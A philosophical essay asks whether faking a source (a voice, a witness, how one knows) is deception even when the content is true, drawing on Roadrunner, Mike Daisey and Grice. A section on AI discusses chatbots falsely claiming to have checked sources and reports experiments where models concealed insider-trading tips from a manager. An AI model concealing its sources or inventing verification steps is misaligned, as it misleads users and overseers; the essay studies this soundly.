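# Is It Deception When the Content Is True but the Source Is Faked?

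## The question, and two cases that raise it

A message can be true while the speaker, witness, recording or method behind it is fake. A filmmaker can play a dead man's real words in a recording the man never made, and a traveller can claim to have seen real factory conditions that he had only heard about. The audience learns something true about the subject but is misled about the source. Philosophers disagree about whether that is deception because they define deception differently. American judges decided a version of the question in the 1960s, in a case about a television commercial for Rapid Shave, a shaving cream. The question now also arises for AI systems, which can copy a voice or fake an old photograph, and which make statements about what they are and how they reached an answer.

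### *Roadrunner*

The documentary *Roadrunner: A Film About Anthony Bourdain* opened in American cinemas in July 2021, three years after the death of Bourdain, a chef who became famous as a writer and television host. The director, Morgan Neville, still wanted Bourdain to narrate the film, and most of the narration comes from real recordings. Pearson (2021), in *‘Roadrunner’ Features Some Anthony Bourdain Voiceovers Created Using Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed Neville, who had gone through Bourdain's voice-over sessions, audiobooks, podcasts and radio interviews and sorted the best lines by theme in a 500-page spreadsheet. But Bourdain never recorded some of the things he wrote. For these, Neville and his team spent months building an AI model of his voice, trained on more than ten hours of speech, according to The Week's *New Anthony Bourdain documentary controversially uses an 'A.I.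 model of his voice'*.

The model generated three lines, roughly 45 seconds in total, according to *Will the Real Anthony Bourdain Please Stand Up?* (Gibson, 2021). One comes from an email to a friend, the artist David Choe, quoted in *'Roadrunner' director defends use of AI technology in Anthony Bourdain documentary* (McCarthy, 2021): "You are successful, and I am successful, and I'm wondering: Are you happy?" Neville did not tell the audience. He wanted the synthetic lines to blend in with the recordings unnoticed, according to Limbong's *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?*. The public found out because Helen Rosner, a writer for The New Yorker, asked him how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own email. Neville told her, and joked that a "documentary-ethics panel" could discuss it later. He had still not publicly identified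 the other two lines when The Daily Beast published *Director Defends Resurrecting Anthony Bourdain With AI* in February 2026.

His main defence is that the words were Bourdain's. "We weren't putting words in his mouth," he told Pearson. William Little, who teaches a course on film and AI at the University of Virginia, made a similar point in UVA Today's *Parts Unknown*: Bourdain did "say" the words, only in writing, and inventing them would have been different. The critic Jason Sheehan, whom Limbong quotes, compared the film with Ken Burns's series on the American Civil War, in which the actor Sam Waterston reads Abraham Lincoln's letters. That comparison helps Neville less than it seems to. Lincoln died before the phonograph existed, so viewers know they are hearing an actor. Burns's series is good evidence that a filmmaker may give a dead man's writing a voice, but it doesn't show whether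 he may pass that voice off as the dead man's own.

The complaint was mostly about that second thing. A reviewer, in The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead*, remembered wondering why Bourdain would have recorded himself reading a private email, perhaps for some unpublished memoir, and felt "duped" on learning that he never had. The reading also suggested to the reviewer that Bourdain was comfortable sharing the letter. Any viewers who drew that conclusion drew it about Bourdain himself, not just about the soundtrack. Gibson adds that nobody knows whether Bourdain would have sounded playful, angry, or melancholy, and the model had to produce one particular delivery. So even though the words are exact, we should be careful about saying that everything the audience heard about Bourdain was true.

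Some of the anger was about permission instead. Neville said that Bourdain's widow and his literary executor had approved, and Ottavia Bourdain replied that she was certainly not the one who had said he would have been cool with it. Lydia Tenaglia, who produced Bourdain's television shows for years, thought he would have "gotten a big laugh" out of the voice, as MovieMaker reported. In WNYC Studios' *Audio Simulation of the Late Anthony Bourdain's Voice Raises Questions About AI*, the journalist Karen Hao separates consent from disclosure. The distinction matters because even if Bourdain had signed a release before he died, viewers would still have believed that they were listening to a recording. Hao contrasts this case with *Welcome to Chechnya* (2020), whose director used AI to give different faces to activists at risk of being killed. He announced this at the start and left a faint halo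 around the altered faces, and Hao describes the film as a widely celebrated use of much the same technology.

### Mike Daisey and the Apple factory

In January 2012 the American public radio programme This American Life broadcast part of a stage monologue by Mike Daisey about his 2010 trip to Shenzhen, China, where suppliers assemble Apple's products. The episode, *Mr. Daisey and the Apple Factory* (2012), became the programme's most downloaded. Two months later the host, Ira Glass, withdrew it on air in *Retraction* (2012). Rob Schmitz, a reporter based in Shanghai, had doubted details of the story and used a web search to find Daisey's interpreter, Cathy Lee, who contradicted much of it.

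In his retraction, Glass told listeners that what Daisey had said about Apple and its supplier Foxconn was true, and that other journalists, advocacy groups and Apple's own audit reports had confirmed it. Apple's auditors had found 91 underage workers at ten facilities in 2010. Workers at an Apple supplier had been poisoned by n-hexane, a screen cleaner that damages the nerves. Charles Duhigg of The New York Times, whom Glass brought in to review the record, added that in every year since 2007 at least half of the factories Apple audited had broken its 60-hour limit on the work week.

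Daisey had made up his own part in the story. In the monologue he meets a group of hexane victims whose hands shake so badly that most of them cannot pick up a glass. The poisoning had happened in Suzhou, nearly a thousand miles from Shenzhen, and Daisey admitted to Schmitz and Glass that he had met no victims, only people in Hong Kong who knew some. He also lowered the number of factories he said he had visited from ten to five (Lee remembered three). He stood by two of the most affecting scenes. In one, a girl at the Foxconn gates told him she was 13. In the other, a man whose hand had been crushed at Foxconn stroked the screen of Daisey's iPad and called it "a kind of magic." Lee remembered the man, but said that he never mentioned working at Foxconn and that the iPad scene did not happen. She remembered no girl who gave her age as 13. Glass believed her. Daisey therefore admitted inventing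 the hexane meeting, while the other two scenes depend on whether one trusts Lee's memory or Daisey's, and his other falsehoods make his account less credible.

Some of what Daisey said about China was false. He described the factory guards as carrying guns, but Schmitz and Lee both said this could not be right, since Chinese law does not let security guards carry them. The girl at the gates misleads less directly. Underage workers did exist, but they were rare, 91 among hundreds of thousands, and Daisey claimed to have met five or six in one group. Anyone who believed him would conclude that they were easy to find. An invented encounter can therefore give a false idea of how common a real thing is. The hexane scene comes closest to true content with a false witness.

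When the programme's fact-checkers asked which factory the poisoned workers came from, Daisey wrote back that it was Wintek. Apple's own report listed a hexane problem at Wintek, so he had named the right company, but the meeting he described never took place. He also gave the checkers a false name for Lee and told them he had no way to reach her. He later argued that he had written theatre, that theatre has its own idea of truth, and that his mistake was letting a journalistic programme broadcast it. Glass answered that he had believed the show when he saw it in a theatre too, because a man on a stage was telling him "this happened to me."

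### Four things that can be faked

The *content* of a message is what it says or shows, apart from where it comes from. Examples are that hexane poisoned workers, or that Bourdain asked his friend whether he was happy. The *source* is the person, event or process that the speaker presents the message as coming from. A message's *provenance* is its actual history, meaning who or what made it, from what, and how it changed along the way. In an honest case, the source and the provenance match. *Modality* is the kind of thing the speaker presents the message as, such as a recording, a re-creation, an eyewitness report or an inference. A *source claim* is anything a message conveys about its source or modality, openly or by implication.

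*Lying*, on most accounts, is asserting what one believes to be false. *Misleading* is causing a false belief by some means other than asserting it, such as making a true statement. *Testimony* is telling someone something so that they may believe it on the teller's word. Daisey gave testimony, and he lied when he said that he had met the hexane victims. Neville never asserts in his film that Bourdain read the email aloud. Viewers inferred it, as Neville intended, because they heard a voice they knew in a film full of real recordings. A rule against lying alone would therefore not cover what Neville did.

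A speaker can falsify a source in at least four ways and leave the content true.

| What the speaker fakes | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | An assistant signs the head teacher's name, without asking, to a correct notice about a school closure | A chatbot gives correct advice under the name and photograph of a nurse who does not exist |
| How the speaker knows | A neighbour who read that a road is closed says "I just drove past it" | A chatbot gives the right opening hours and says it has just checked the museum's website, when it has not |
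| What kind of record it is | Someone writes an accurate diary entry years later and dates it to the day | A producer shows an AI-made newspaper page about a real event as if it came from an archive |
| How the result was produced | A pupil copies the right answer and adds working she never did | An AI system solves a sum correctly and describes steps it did not use |

The newspaper page is a realistic case. In 2023 a group of documentary producers, the Archival Producers Alliance, published an open letter about undisclosed uses of AI in their industry. The critic Alissa Wilkinson quotes from the letter's list in a 2025 New York Times column, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Can you believe the documentary you’re watching?*. The list includes "fake newspaper articles" and synthetic historical voices that audiences take for primary sources.

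Real cases often mix the four. Daisey mainly faked how he knew. A month before the retraction he told a television interviewer, "I saw all the things that everyone's been reporting," which is a nearly pure case of falsely claiming eyewitness knowledge. *Roadrunner* is harder to place. Bourdain wrote the words, so in one sense he is the speaker, but a model generated the voice, and the film presents the synthetic audio as a recording.

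### Two answers

One answer is that honesty concerns only whether what a speaker conveys about the world is true. The audience of *Roadrunner* learned what Bourdain really wrote to Choe, and Daisey's listeners learned that hexane really had injured people who make Apple's products. Someone who holds this view can still blame Neville for using a dead man's voice without clear permission, and Daisey for his other inventions and the trouble he made for Glass. But faking the source would not by itself make either man dishonest.

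The rival answer is that honesty also covers what a speaker leads the audience to believe about the source. Dominic Lees, who studies AI in film, spoke for many angry viewers when he said he could not watch another Neville documentary without thinking "You deliberately deceived me," as The Daily Beast reported. His complaint does not depend on Neville getting any fact about Bourdain wrong.

The first answer depends on the phrase "about the world." Whether Daisey met poisoned workers is also a fact about the world, so the answer needs some way to separate a message's subject from its source. That is hard in both cases, because Daisey's monologue was about his trip as well as Apple, and *Roadrunner* is about Bourdain, so whether he ever read that email aloud is partly a question about the film's subject. A defender might reply that listeners cared about the factories and not about Daisey's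 trip. Glass's team had worked on roughly that principle, since he said their main concern in checking the story was whether the claims about Apple and Foxconn were true. They then withdrew the episode even though they still stood by its main claims about Apple, which suggests that they had come to think the principle wrong, at least for journalism.

The second answer is hard to limit, because audiences are mistaken about the origins of nearly everything they hear. Melissa Harris-Perry, who interviewed Hao for WNYC Studios, brought up Auto-Tune, the pitch-correction software. T-Pain uses it so heavily that everyone can hear it, but much of the time it is used to make listeners believe that an out-of-tune singer sang in tune, and few people call that fraud. Neville made a similar point in 2026 when he said that a sound engineer bringing out some frequencies in a mix twenty years ago was already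 using "some version of AI." This is a weak defence of *Roadrunner*, because a listener to a remixed tape still hears something that Bourdain said into a microphone. But anyone who wants honesty to cover sources has to explain why that difference matters and the engineer's adjustments do not.

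## Deceiving someone about the source and not about the facts

Philosophers usually define deception in terms of false beliefs, without restricting what the beliefs are about, so it is fairly easy to show that faking a source is deception. It is harder to say exactly what the faker deceives people about, and harder still to say whether a machine that may have no intentions can deceive anyone.

### What the definitions require

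*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Edwin Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that the other person come to hold the false belief. It must also be deliberate. In one example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians," meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis. On the traditional definition, she has misled him without deceiving him, because she did not intend the mistake.

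Mahon's own version adds that the deceiver must bring about the evidence on which the victim forms or keeps the false belief. Suppose Andrew wants Ben to believe that there are vampires in England. Andrew does not deceive Ben if he causes the belief by drugging him or operating on his brain, or by getting him to read somebody else's book about English vampires. He does deceive Ben if he writes the book himself.

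This condition fits most faked sources well, since a forged letter or a synthetic recording is manufactured evidence. But someone who knows that a clip is synthetic and gets a friend to watch it looks a lot like Andrew with the other author's book, and so would not count as deceiving the friend, which is an awkward result. A defender of the condition could answer that sending the clip without a warning is new evidence, because friends don't usually send each other things they know to be fake. But then handing over the vampire book would seem to be evidence too.

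Neither definition requires a false statement, or any statement at all. Someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. True statements can also deceive. When Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week, she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. Her answer is true, but it suggests that she hasn't seen him, when in fact she went out with him the night before.

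In Mary's case the false belief is still about the subject of the conversation. Mahon also mentions someone who makes a truthful statement while faking an accent, and there the false belief is about the speaker. Suppose a man from Leeds puts on a Glasgow accent and correctly tells a tourist that the last train leaves at 11:15. The tourist now has a true belief about the train, but he has deceived her about where he comes from, and checking the timetable wouldn't reveal that.

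### The letter from Guinevere

Lynch (2009) gives a more elaborate case in *Deception and the Nature of Truth*. Suppose you think Guinevere hates you, when she is in love with you. Lynch pretends to be Guinevere and writes you a love letter. You change your mind, and things end well. You now correctly believe that she loves you, but you also falsely believe that she wrote the letter.

Lynch arrives at this example while revising a definition of deception. He starts from the idea that a deceiver "willfully" causes a false belief, where an unconscious motive is enough to make an act willful. Then he considers the shell game. A con man hides a penny under one of three shells, moves them around and distracts the player, who loses track and has to guess. The player may be confused without having a false belief about where the penny is, but Lynch thinks the con man has still deceived him. So Lynch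 changes the definition to say that a deceiver causes the victim to fail to believe what is true. The letter is a problem for this version too, because its reader ends up believing the truth about Guinevere even though Lynch has plainly tricked him.

Deception is always about something, the paper concludes. Lynch has deceived the reader about who wrote the letter, but not about Guinevere's devotion. One person deceives another about a matter only if they willfully cause that person to miss the truth about that same matter. The paper presents this only as a necessary condition, though it suggests there are good reasons to treat it as sufficient too.

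The question "Is *Roadrunner* deceptive?" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify what viewers might be deceived about. Neville deceived many of them about whether Bourdain had ever read aloud what he wrote to David Choe, but not about what he wrote. Daisey deceived his listeners about whether he had met workers poisoned by hexane, though hexane had in fact poisoned workers.

Deception about the source can't always be separated from deception about the facts, even in Lynch's own example. The reader also falsely believes that Guinevere decided to tell him she loved him and that she chose these words to do it. These beliefs are about Guinevere as much as about the letter. If he writes back, she won't know what he is talking about. When a message is about its supposed sender, a false source nearly always creates some false beliefs about that person too.

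Lynch and Mahon also disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deceiving them. Mahon says it does not, because not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking that it is Riga. Suppose a producer removes every clue to a synthetic clip's origin, so that viewers have no idea what they are looking at. Lynch's condition covers this case because the producer has caused viewers to miss the truth about the clip, but Mahon's definition does not because they have no false belief. A faked source normally gives the audience a false belief about the origin, and then both accounts apply.

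### The argument by premises

The case for calling a faked source deceptive can now be set out in three lines.

1. Someone who fakes a source intentionally causes the audience to have a false belief about the source.
2. Intentionally causing someone to have a false belief about a matter is deceiving them about that matter.
3. So someone who fakes a source deceives the audience about the source, even if the content is true.

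The truth of the content makes no difference because neither premise is about it. The conclusion also doesn't imply that the faker has done anything wrong. A woman who forges a note from the tennis club to get her friend to a surprise party deceives the friend about who sent it, but few people would object.

A faked source deceives only people who have a belief about the source, and some of the audience may have none. But people believe many things they have never put into words. Someone half-watching *Roadrunner* might take in what Bourdain asked his friend and never wonder how the film-makers got the audio. If somebody asked her a minute later who had been speaking, she would probably say Bourdain, and she would be surprised to learn that a model had generated the voice. That is good evidence that she had a belief about the source all along. Most statements imply something about where they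 come from, so most hearers will have such a belief. But a museum visitor may read an accurate plaque and never glance at the name of the invented historian who supposedly wrote it, in which case whoever made up the historian has tried to deceive her and failed. A film or broadcast with a faked source may therefore deceive only part of its audience.

It is harder to decide what the faker must believe. Suppose someone posts an old photograph of a flood as genuine without having any idea whether it is, and it turns out to be a fake. Under the traditional definition this is not deception, because the person did not believe that the photograph was fake. Under Thomas Carson's variant, which Mahon discusses, it is, because it is enough that the deceiver does not believe the thing to be true. In the standard example, Michael has no belief about the condition of a bridge but convinces Gertrude that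 it is safe, when it is dangerous. Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, sets a similar condition, that the deceiver offers what she takes to be fake or insufficient evidence for something she thinks false or is not convinced of. Carson's version seems right for faked sources, because otherwise people could avoid the charge of deception by deliberately not checking whether a source is genuine.

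The premise that someone who fakes a source intends a false belief about it has a real exception, because the faker may not care what the audience believes. A producer might use a synthetic voice because it is cheaper than an actor, without considering whether viewers will take it for a recording. His choice causes some viewers to make that mistake, but he didn't intend it, so under the intentional definitions he has misled them but not deceived them. The exception doesn't cover Neville, who wanted the synthetic lines to pass unnoticed. It may also stop covering the producer once viewers write in to praise the "archive recordings", because he then knows about their mistake. If he doesn't correct them, he deceives them under Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan's much wider 1977 definition, which also counts allowing someone to keep a false belief as deception.

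The other premise, that intentionally causing a false belief is always deception, can also be disputed. *Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen 2017) argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deceptive, and Mahon's evidence condition excludes the brain surgeon for a related reason. If either is right, the premise is too broad, but it can be restricted to false beliefs that the deceiver causes by producing evidence for them. Nearly every faked source still qualifies, because a forged signature or a copied voice works by being evidence of who is speaking.

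Finally, none of these definitions requires the false belief to be important. Correcting a singer's pitch can still deceive listeners even if their false belief seems trivial, just as a white lie is still a lie. Whether a false source is serious enough to forbid is a separate question.

The argument still holds after these tests, in a slightly reduced form. Faking a source is deception about the source whenever the faker intends the audience to be wrong about it and they are. Someone who thinks honesty concerns only what a speaker conveys about the world could accept this and reply that honesty rules need not cover deception about sources, but they could no longer say that Neville deceived nobody.

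### Deceiving someone into the truth

On Lynch's account, the forger does not deceive the reader about Guinevere's love. *Dissecting Deception* reports that the linguist Dariusz Galasiński takes a different view, that inducing a true belief by false means can be deception. If he is right, the forger deceived the reader into believing that Guinevere loves him, even if the belief is true.

This has some merit. If the reader found out about the forgery, he might well complain, "You tricked me into believing that she loved me," and the complaint would still make sense after Guinevere had confirmed that she did. *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (Krstić 2025) similarly requires a self-deceiver to become "misled about" a subject. Krstić chooses this wording partly to cover people whose belief is true but unjustified. The reader of the letter seems to be in that position, since a forgery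 persuaded him that Guinevere loved him.

A story by Jean-Paul Sartre, which Mahon uses for another purpose, shows the risk in going further. Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner of the Fascists in the Spanish Civil War, tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins, but by bad luck Gris really is in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. They acquire a true belief from an insincere statement, which seems as clear a case of false means as any. Yet it would be very strange to say that Ibbieta deceives them about where Gris is, since they go to the right place. He does deceive them about whether he is telling them what he believes.

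Galasiński holds only that such cases *can* be deception, so he need not accept the strange result. But he would need to distinguish the case of Ibbieta's guards from that of Guinevere's admirer. An obvious difference is that the forger wanted his victim to believe the truth, while Ibbieta wanted the guards to believe a falsehood. It would be odd if that difference made the forger, rather than Ibbieta, the one who deceives about the content.

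Much of the disagreement may arise because one sentence can express two beliefs. In Annette Barnes's example, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a real but reclusive rabbit lives. Evelyn sees the fake and phones to say, "I am looking at a rabbit in my garden!" There is a rabbit in her garden, but she isn't looking at it. Lynch would say that Alyce has deceived Evelyn about what she is looking at, but not about whether there is a rabbit in the garden. This description seems to cover everything that went wrong, and it is useful to anyone writing an honesty rule because it requires the accuser to name the false belief. When underhanded methods leave no false belief, as when a drug makes someone believe a truth, "manipulated" seems a better word than "deceived."

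### When a faked source is also a lie

Lying requires a statement, so many faked sources are not lies. On the usual view that Mahon describes, a civilian who wears a police uniform may deceive people but does not lie, because wearing a uniform is not stating anything. The same goes for using a synthetic voice. But if Neville had added the caption "Anthony Bourdain, recorded reading an email to a friend," he would have been lying.

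If Lynch's forger imitates Guinevere's handwriting and leaves the letter unsigned, he may be deceiving without lying. If he writes "It is I, Guinevere, who send you this," he lies, because he states something he believes to be false, even though everything in the letter about her feelings is true. Simply signing her name is probably a lie too, because people can make statements with any conventional sign, including a nod in answer to a question, and they sign letters to say who wrote them.

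A statement about a source can be true by luck. Suppose a dealer sells a photograph as a wartime print, believing it is a modern fake, and it turns out to be genuine. Most philosophers would say that he lied, since they define lying by what the speaker believes. Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying*, found that ordinary people are less sure. In their stories, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is, and he tries to mislead them but accidentally tells them where she is. When participants could answer only yes or no, 78% said in effect that he had lied. When a new group could also choose "tried to tell a lie but failed," 88% chose it, and 2 of 41 called his statement a successful lie. In a third experiment, 10% said that he "actually did lie."

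The yes-or-no result probably reflects disapproval of Jacob, as Turri and Turri suggest, because people who want to condemn him have no other way to do it. Philosophers still disagree about whether a lie has to be false, according to Szutta's *Does lying necessarily involve stating falsehoods?* This dispute hardly affects faked sources, because the faker normally knows where the message came from. His claim about its source is then both false and something he believes to be false, so it is a lie on either view.

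### Can a system without intentions deceive?

A chatbot that gives a museum's correct opening hours but falsely adds that it has just checked the website leaves the user with a false belief about the source. If the company running the chatbot wrote that line into its instructions, the company intended the false belief, and the chatbot is only the means. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, makes the same point about scammers who use a language model to write phishing emails. But he also describes a political campaign whose model sends voters misleading messages that nobody on the staff knew about or intended. The chatbot's claim to have checked the website may well be unintended in the same way.

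*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes two broad ways to respond. One is to weaken the definition so that a deceiver needs no mental states. The other is to look inside the system for states that function roughly like beliefs and intentions. Some researchers keep the human definition. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), for example, defines deception by a language model as a "deliberate attempt" to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. But it is hard to find out what a model considers false. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a model's beliefs change easily with its context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role in it.

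Tarsney takes the first way. He judges a statement by whether it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse if they had all the relevant information and enough time to think. He argues that a system that can talk its operators into connecting it to other computers is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head." Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, quotes a version of this definition in which a statement is deceptive "with respect to question Q," which is very close to Lynch's "with regard to." The chatbot's remark is deceptive with respect to whether the chatbot looked, but not with respect to when the museum opens. *Generative AI and Four Types of Deception* (2025), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, also drops intent, partly because nobody can tell from outside whether it was present.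 The first type of deception it lists concerns a source, since the user thinks that a chatbot is a human being.

Thormann objects that defining deception by its effects makes mere errors deceptive. There is no seahorse emoji, but suppose a model has learned from internet forums that there is one, tells a user so, and links to a forum post. The user ends up worse informed, so the statement is deceptive on Tarsney's definition, although the model has passed on what it learned. Thormann grants that Tarsney was defining deceptive statements and not strategic deception. Counting some errors as deceptive may be acceptable in a rule meant to protect users, but as an account of what deceiving is, the definition leaves out the difference between Steffi and Daisey.

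Functional definitions are meant to keep that difference without appealing to intentions. Krstić holds that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. A thing's function is what natural selection, or some comparable process, recently selected it for. Female *Photuris* fireflies answer the flashes of *Photinus* males with the signal of a *Photinus* female, and eat the males that come down. The female need not intend to mislead anyone, but her signal evolved because it misleads males. Krstić thinks people can also deceive without intending to. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna to widen their pupils because it made them more attractive. On his account, it did so by giving a false impression of sexual interest, but the women didn't know that.

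Training is arguably a comparable selection process. If human raters believed answers that claimed a fresh check, and preferred them for that reason, then training would have favoured the claim because it misled people. The claim would be deceptive on Krstić's account even if the model intended nothing. The producer's case is different because he chose the synthetic voice for its low price.

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in the survey *AI Deception*, also call their definition functional, but they require a benefit to the deceiver. A system deceives when it sends a signal, the receiver forms a belief that doesn't match the system's own and acts reasonably on it, and the action benefits or could benefit the system. They offer three useful tests for separating deception from hallucination, which is content a model makes up by mistake. They ask whether the false signal becomes more likely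 when it benefits the system, whether it recurs in similar situations, and whether it changes what people do. Oddly, the definition is supposed to avoid assumptions about mental states but still relies on comparing the receiver's belief with the system's. It also allows the receiver's belief to be true. Ibbieta's guards would then count as deceived about where Gris was, since they acted on a belief that Ibbieta did not share and released him afterwards.

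Thormann's proposal takes the second approach. He defines belief-like and desire-like states by how they combine to guide behaviour, so broadly that even a thermostat has them in a very limited form. A system strategically deceives someone when three states together cause its behaviour: a belief-like state that something is false, a desire-like state that the other party believe it, and a belief-like state that the behaviour will bring this about. Whether the museum chatbot deceives depends on which definition is used.

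| Definition | When the invented website check is deception |
|---|---|
| Traditional | The chatbot believes that it did not check and intends the user to think that it did |
| Tarsney | The remark tends to give users a belief about the check that they would reject if fully informed |
| Krstić | Training, or some similar process, favoured such remarks because they mislead |
| Chen and colleagues | The user's belief differs from the system's, and what the user then does benefits the system |
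| Thormann | Belief-like and desire-like states about what the user will think cause the remark |

Experiments can help determine whether a system meets the stricter definitions. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, begins with a machine that flips one coin to decide whether it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and will not admit it. Nothing in the machine selects the denial because it misleads, even though the output looks like deception.

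Shkolnikov then tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, in a simulated trading firm. Each model's character had traded on a secret tip about a merger and was asked whether non-public information had reached it before the announcement, which is a question about its source. With no money at stake, the preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 for Qwen when the manager did not already know about it. The effect depended heavily on how he framed the question, at 59 and 25 points with positive wording but 8 and 1 with negative wording. Models answering at random would show no such effect, so these two were at least sensitive to whether a false answer could mislead. The result does not establish whether they had a deceptive aim of their own. When Shkolnikov explicitly told them to present the trade as the result of public analysis, concealment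 rose by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen above the level that a motive alone produced.

The same method would work for the museum chatbot. In half the trials, researchers could tell it that the user can see a log of every page it has opened. If it claimed to have checked equally often in both cases, the claim would look more like a habit picked up from its training text. If it made the claim mainly in the other trials, that would be evidence that it did so partly to mislead the user.

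## What a statement tells the hearer about its source

A driver asks her neighbour about the road into town. It is closed, but he knows this only from the council's website. He could tell her, falsely, "I saw that it's closed," or just say "It's closed" while taking off a wet coat, so that she assumes he has come from there. In Turkish he would also have to choose a verb ending, and one ending suggests that the speaker saw what happened. A speaker can therefore state a source, imply one or mark one in the grammar, and can mislead in any of these ways while telling the truth about the road.

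A speaker who states a false source says something false. If the neighbour says "I saw that it's closed" when he didn't, he makes a true claim about the road and a false one about himself, so he is lying, as Daisey was when he claimed to have met poisoned workers. If honesty covered only the subject of a message, a rule against lying would have to exempt this lie, which would be strange. The real disputes are about implied and grammatical sources, where the speaker can answer that he never said he saw anything.

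### Grice's maxims

Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gives the standard account of how people convey more than they say. He treats conversation as a joint effort governed by the Cooperative Principle, that each speaker should contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. Grice divides the more specific maxims under this principle into four groups.

- *Quantity*: give as much information as the conversation requires, and no more.
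- *Quality*: try to say what is true. Don't say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- *Relation*: be relevant.
- *Manner*: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

Hearers expect speakers to follow these maxims, so they can work out things the speaker hasn't said. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and someone else answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The second speaker may be suggesting, without saying so, that the friend is the sort of person who would steal. Grice calls this kind of suggestion an *implicature*.

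The maxim about adequate evidence connects a statement to its source only loosely, because it requires enough evidence but not a particular kind. The neighbour follows it if the council's website is reliable. Daisey followed it when he said that hexane had injured workers, since Apple's report supported him.

Grice compares his maxims with what people expect from each other in practical tasks. For Quality, his example is that someone helping to bake a cake should hand over sugar, not salt, and a real spoon, not a trick one made of rubber. A true statement with a false source seems to meet this standard, like real sugar in another brand's packet. His comparison for Manner fits faked sources better, because there he expects a partner to "make it clear what contribution he is making." A film-maker who presents a synthetic voice as a recording does not do that, even if every word is accurate.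 Grice's own Manner maxims are about phrasing, so this stretches them, but it is a reason to think a cooperative speaker should be clear about modality as well as content.

He also discusses conflicts between the maxims, as when a speaker can't be as informative as the conversation requires without going beyond the evidence. An honest speaker might then give a vaguer answer, or opt out openly by saying "my lips are sealed." Faking the source is a dishonest way out of the same difficulty. Daisey could have said he had only heard about the hexane victims, but he claimed to have met them because it made a much better scene.

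### From "it's closed" to "I saw it"

The course handout *Grice's System* outlines Grice's general pattern of reasoning for working out an implicature. The hearer starts from what the speaker said, assumes that the speaker is cooperating, and asks what the speaker must think for the remark to make sense. The driver could reason like this.

1. My neighbour has said that the road is closed.
2. I have no reason to think he is being uncooperative, so he presumably has adequate evidence.
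3. He has just come in wearing a wet coat, so the obvious evidence is that he saw the closure.
4. I am about to drive there, and I would want to know if he was relying on something weaker, such as last week's notice. A cooperative speaker would have mentioned that.
5. He can expect me to reason in this way, and he has done nothing to stop me.
6. So he has conveyed that he saw it.

She need not go through these steps consciously. People work out implicatures all the time, mostly without being aware of it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*.

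From the assumption of cooperation alone, the driver can infer only that the neighbour has adequate evidence of some kind. The wet coat suggests that the neighbour saw for himself, and the driver's plans give him a reason to say so if he didn't. When a teacher says that Napoleon died on Saint Helena, nobody thinks the teacher was there, so plain statements don't generally imply first-hand knowledge. They do when the speaker seems to have been in a position to see and the hearer would expect to be told if he hadn't. A monologue about the speaker's own trip to Shenzhen meets both conditions. A documentary full of real recordings creates a similar expectation about the next voice on the soundtrack.

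Philosophers test for implicatures by asking whether the speaker can cancel them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker's wording would normally suggest doubt about whether he sees something red, but he can add that he doesn't mean to imply any. The neighbour can do the same. He can consistently say "The road is closed, though I haven't been there, I just read it on the council's website", so when he says only that the road is closed, he implies that he has seen it but doesn't say so. If he had said "I saw that it's closed", he would contradict himself by adding "though I haven't seen it".

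The test gives a less clear result for evidence in general. "The road is closed, but I have no evidence for that" is not strictly contradictory, since a road can be closed without the speaker having any evidence, but it is so odd that the driver would wonder whether the speaker meant the first half. The oddness is greater with statements about taste. "The soup is delicious" suggests that the speaker has tried it, which linguists call the acquaintance inference. Adding "but I haven't tasted it" sounds almost like a contradiction, even though the soup could still be delicious. A restaurant critic who copies a colleague's accurate verdict on a soup therefore gives a fairly definite false impression of his source without mentioning one.

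If the neighbour protests that he never said he saw the road, the cancellation test supports him. But it doesn't show that the driver was careless to infer that he had. Her reasoning was sound, and he could foresee her conclusion and could have prevented it with a few words. Neville could have done the same with a caption saying that a model had generated the voice. Such a caption would not have contradicted anything in *Roadrunner*.

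### Asserting only what one knows

Many philosophers think that one should assert something only if one knows it, which is a stricter standard than having adequate evidence. This view is often called the knowledge norm of assertion, and Timothy Williamson is its best-known defender. One argument for it is that "It's raining, but I don't know that it is" sounds absurd, although both halves could be true. Another is that if a friend has one lottery ticket out of a million, she has almost certainly lost, but it still seems wrong to tell her flatly "You lost" before hearing the result. The natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't yet know that she lost.

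If this is right, someone who says that a road is closed presents himself as knowing that it is, but not as knowing it in any particular way. He could know it by sight, from memory, by reasoning or on somebody else's word, so it makes sense to ask him "How do you know?" The norm rules out guessing and bluffing, but it doesn't require speakers to reveal the source of their knowledge.

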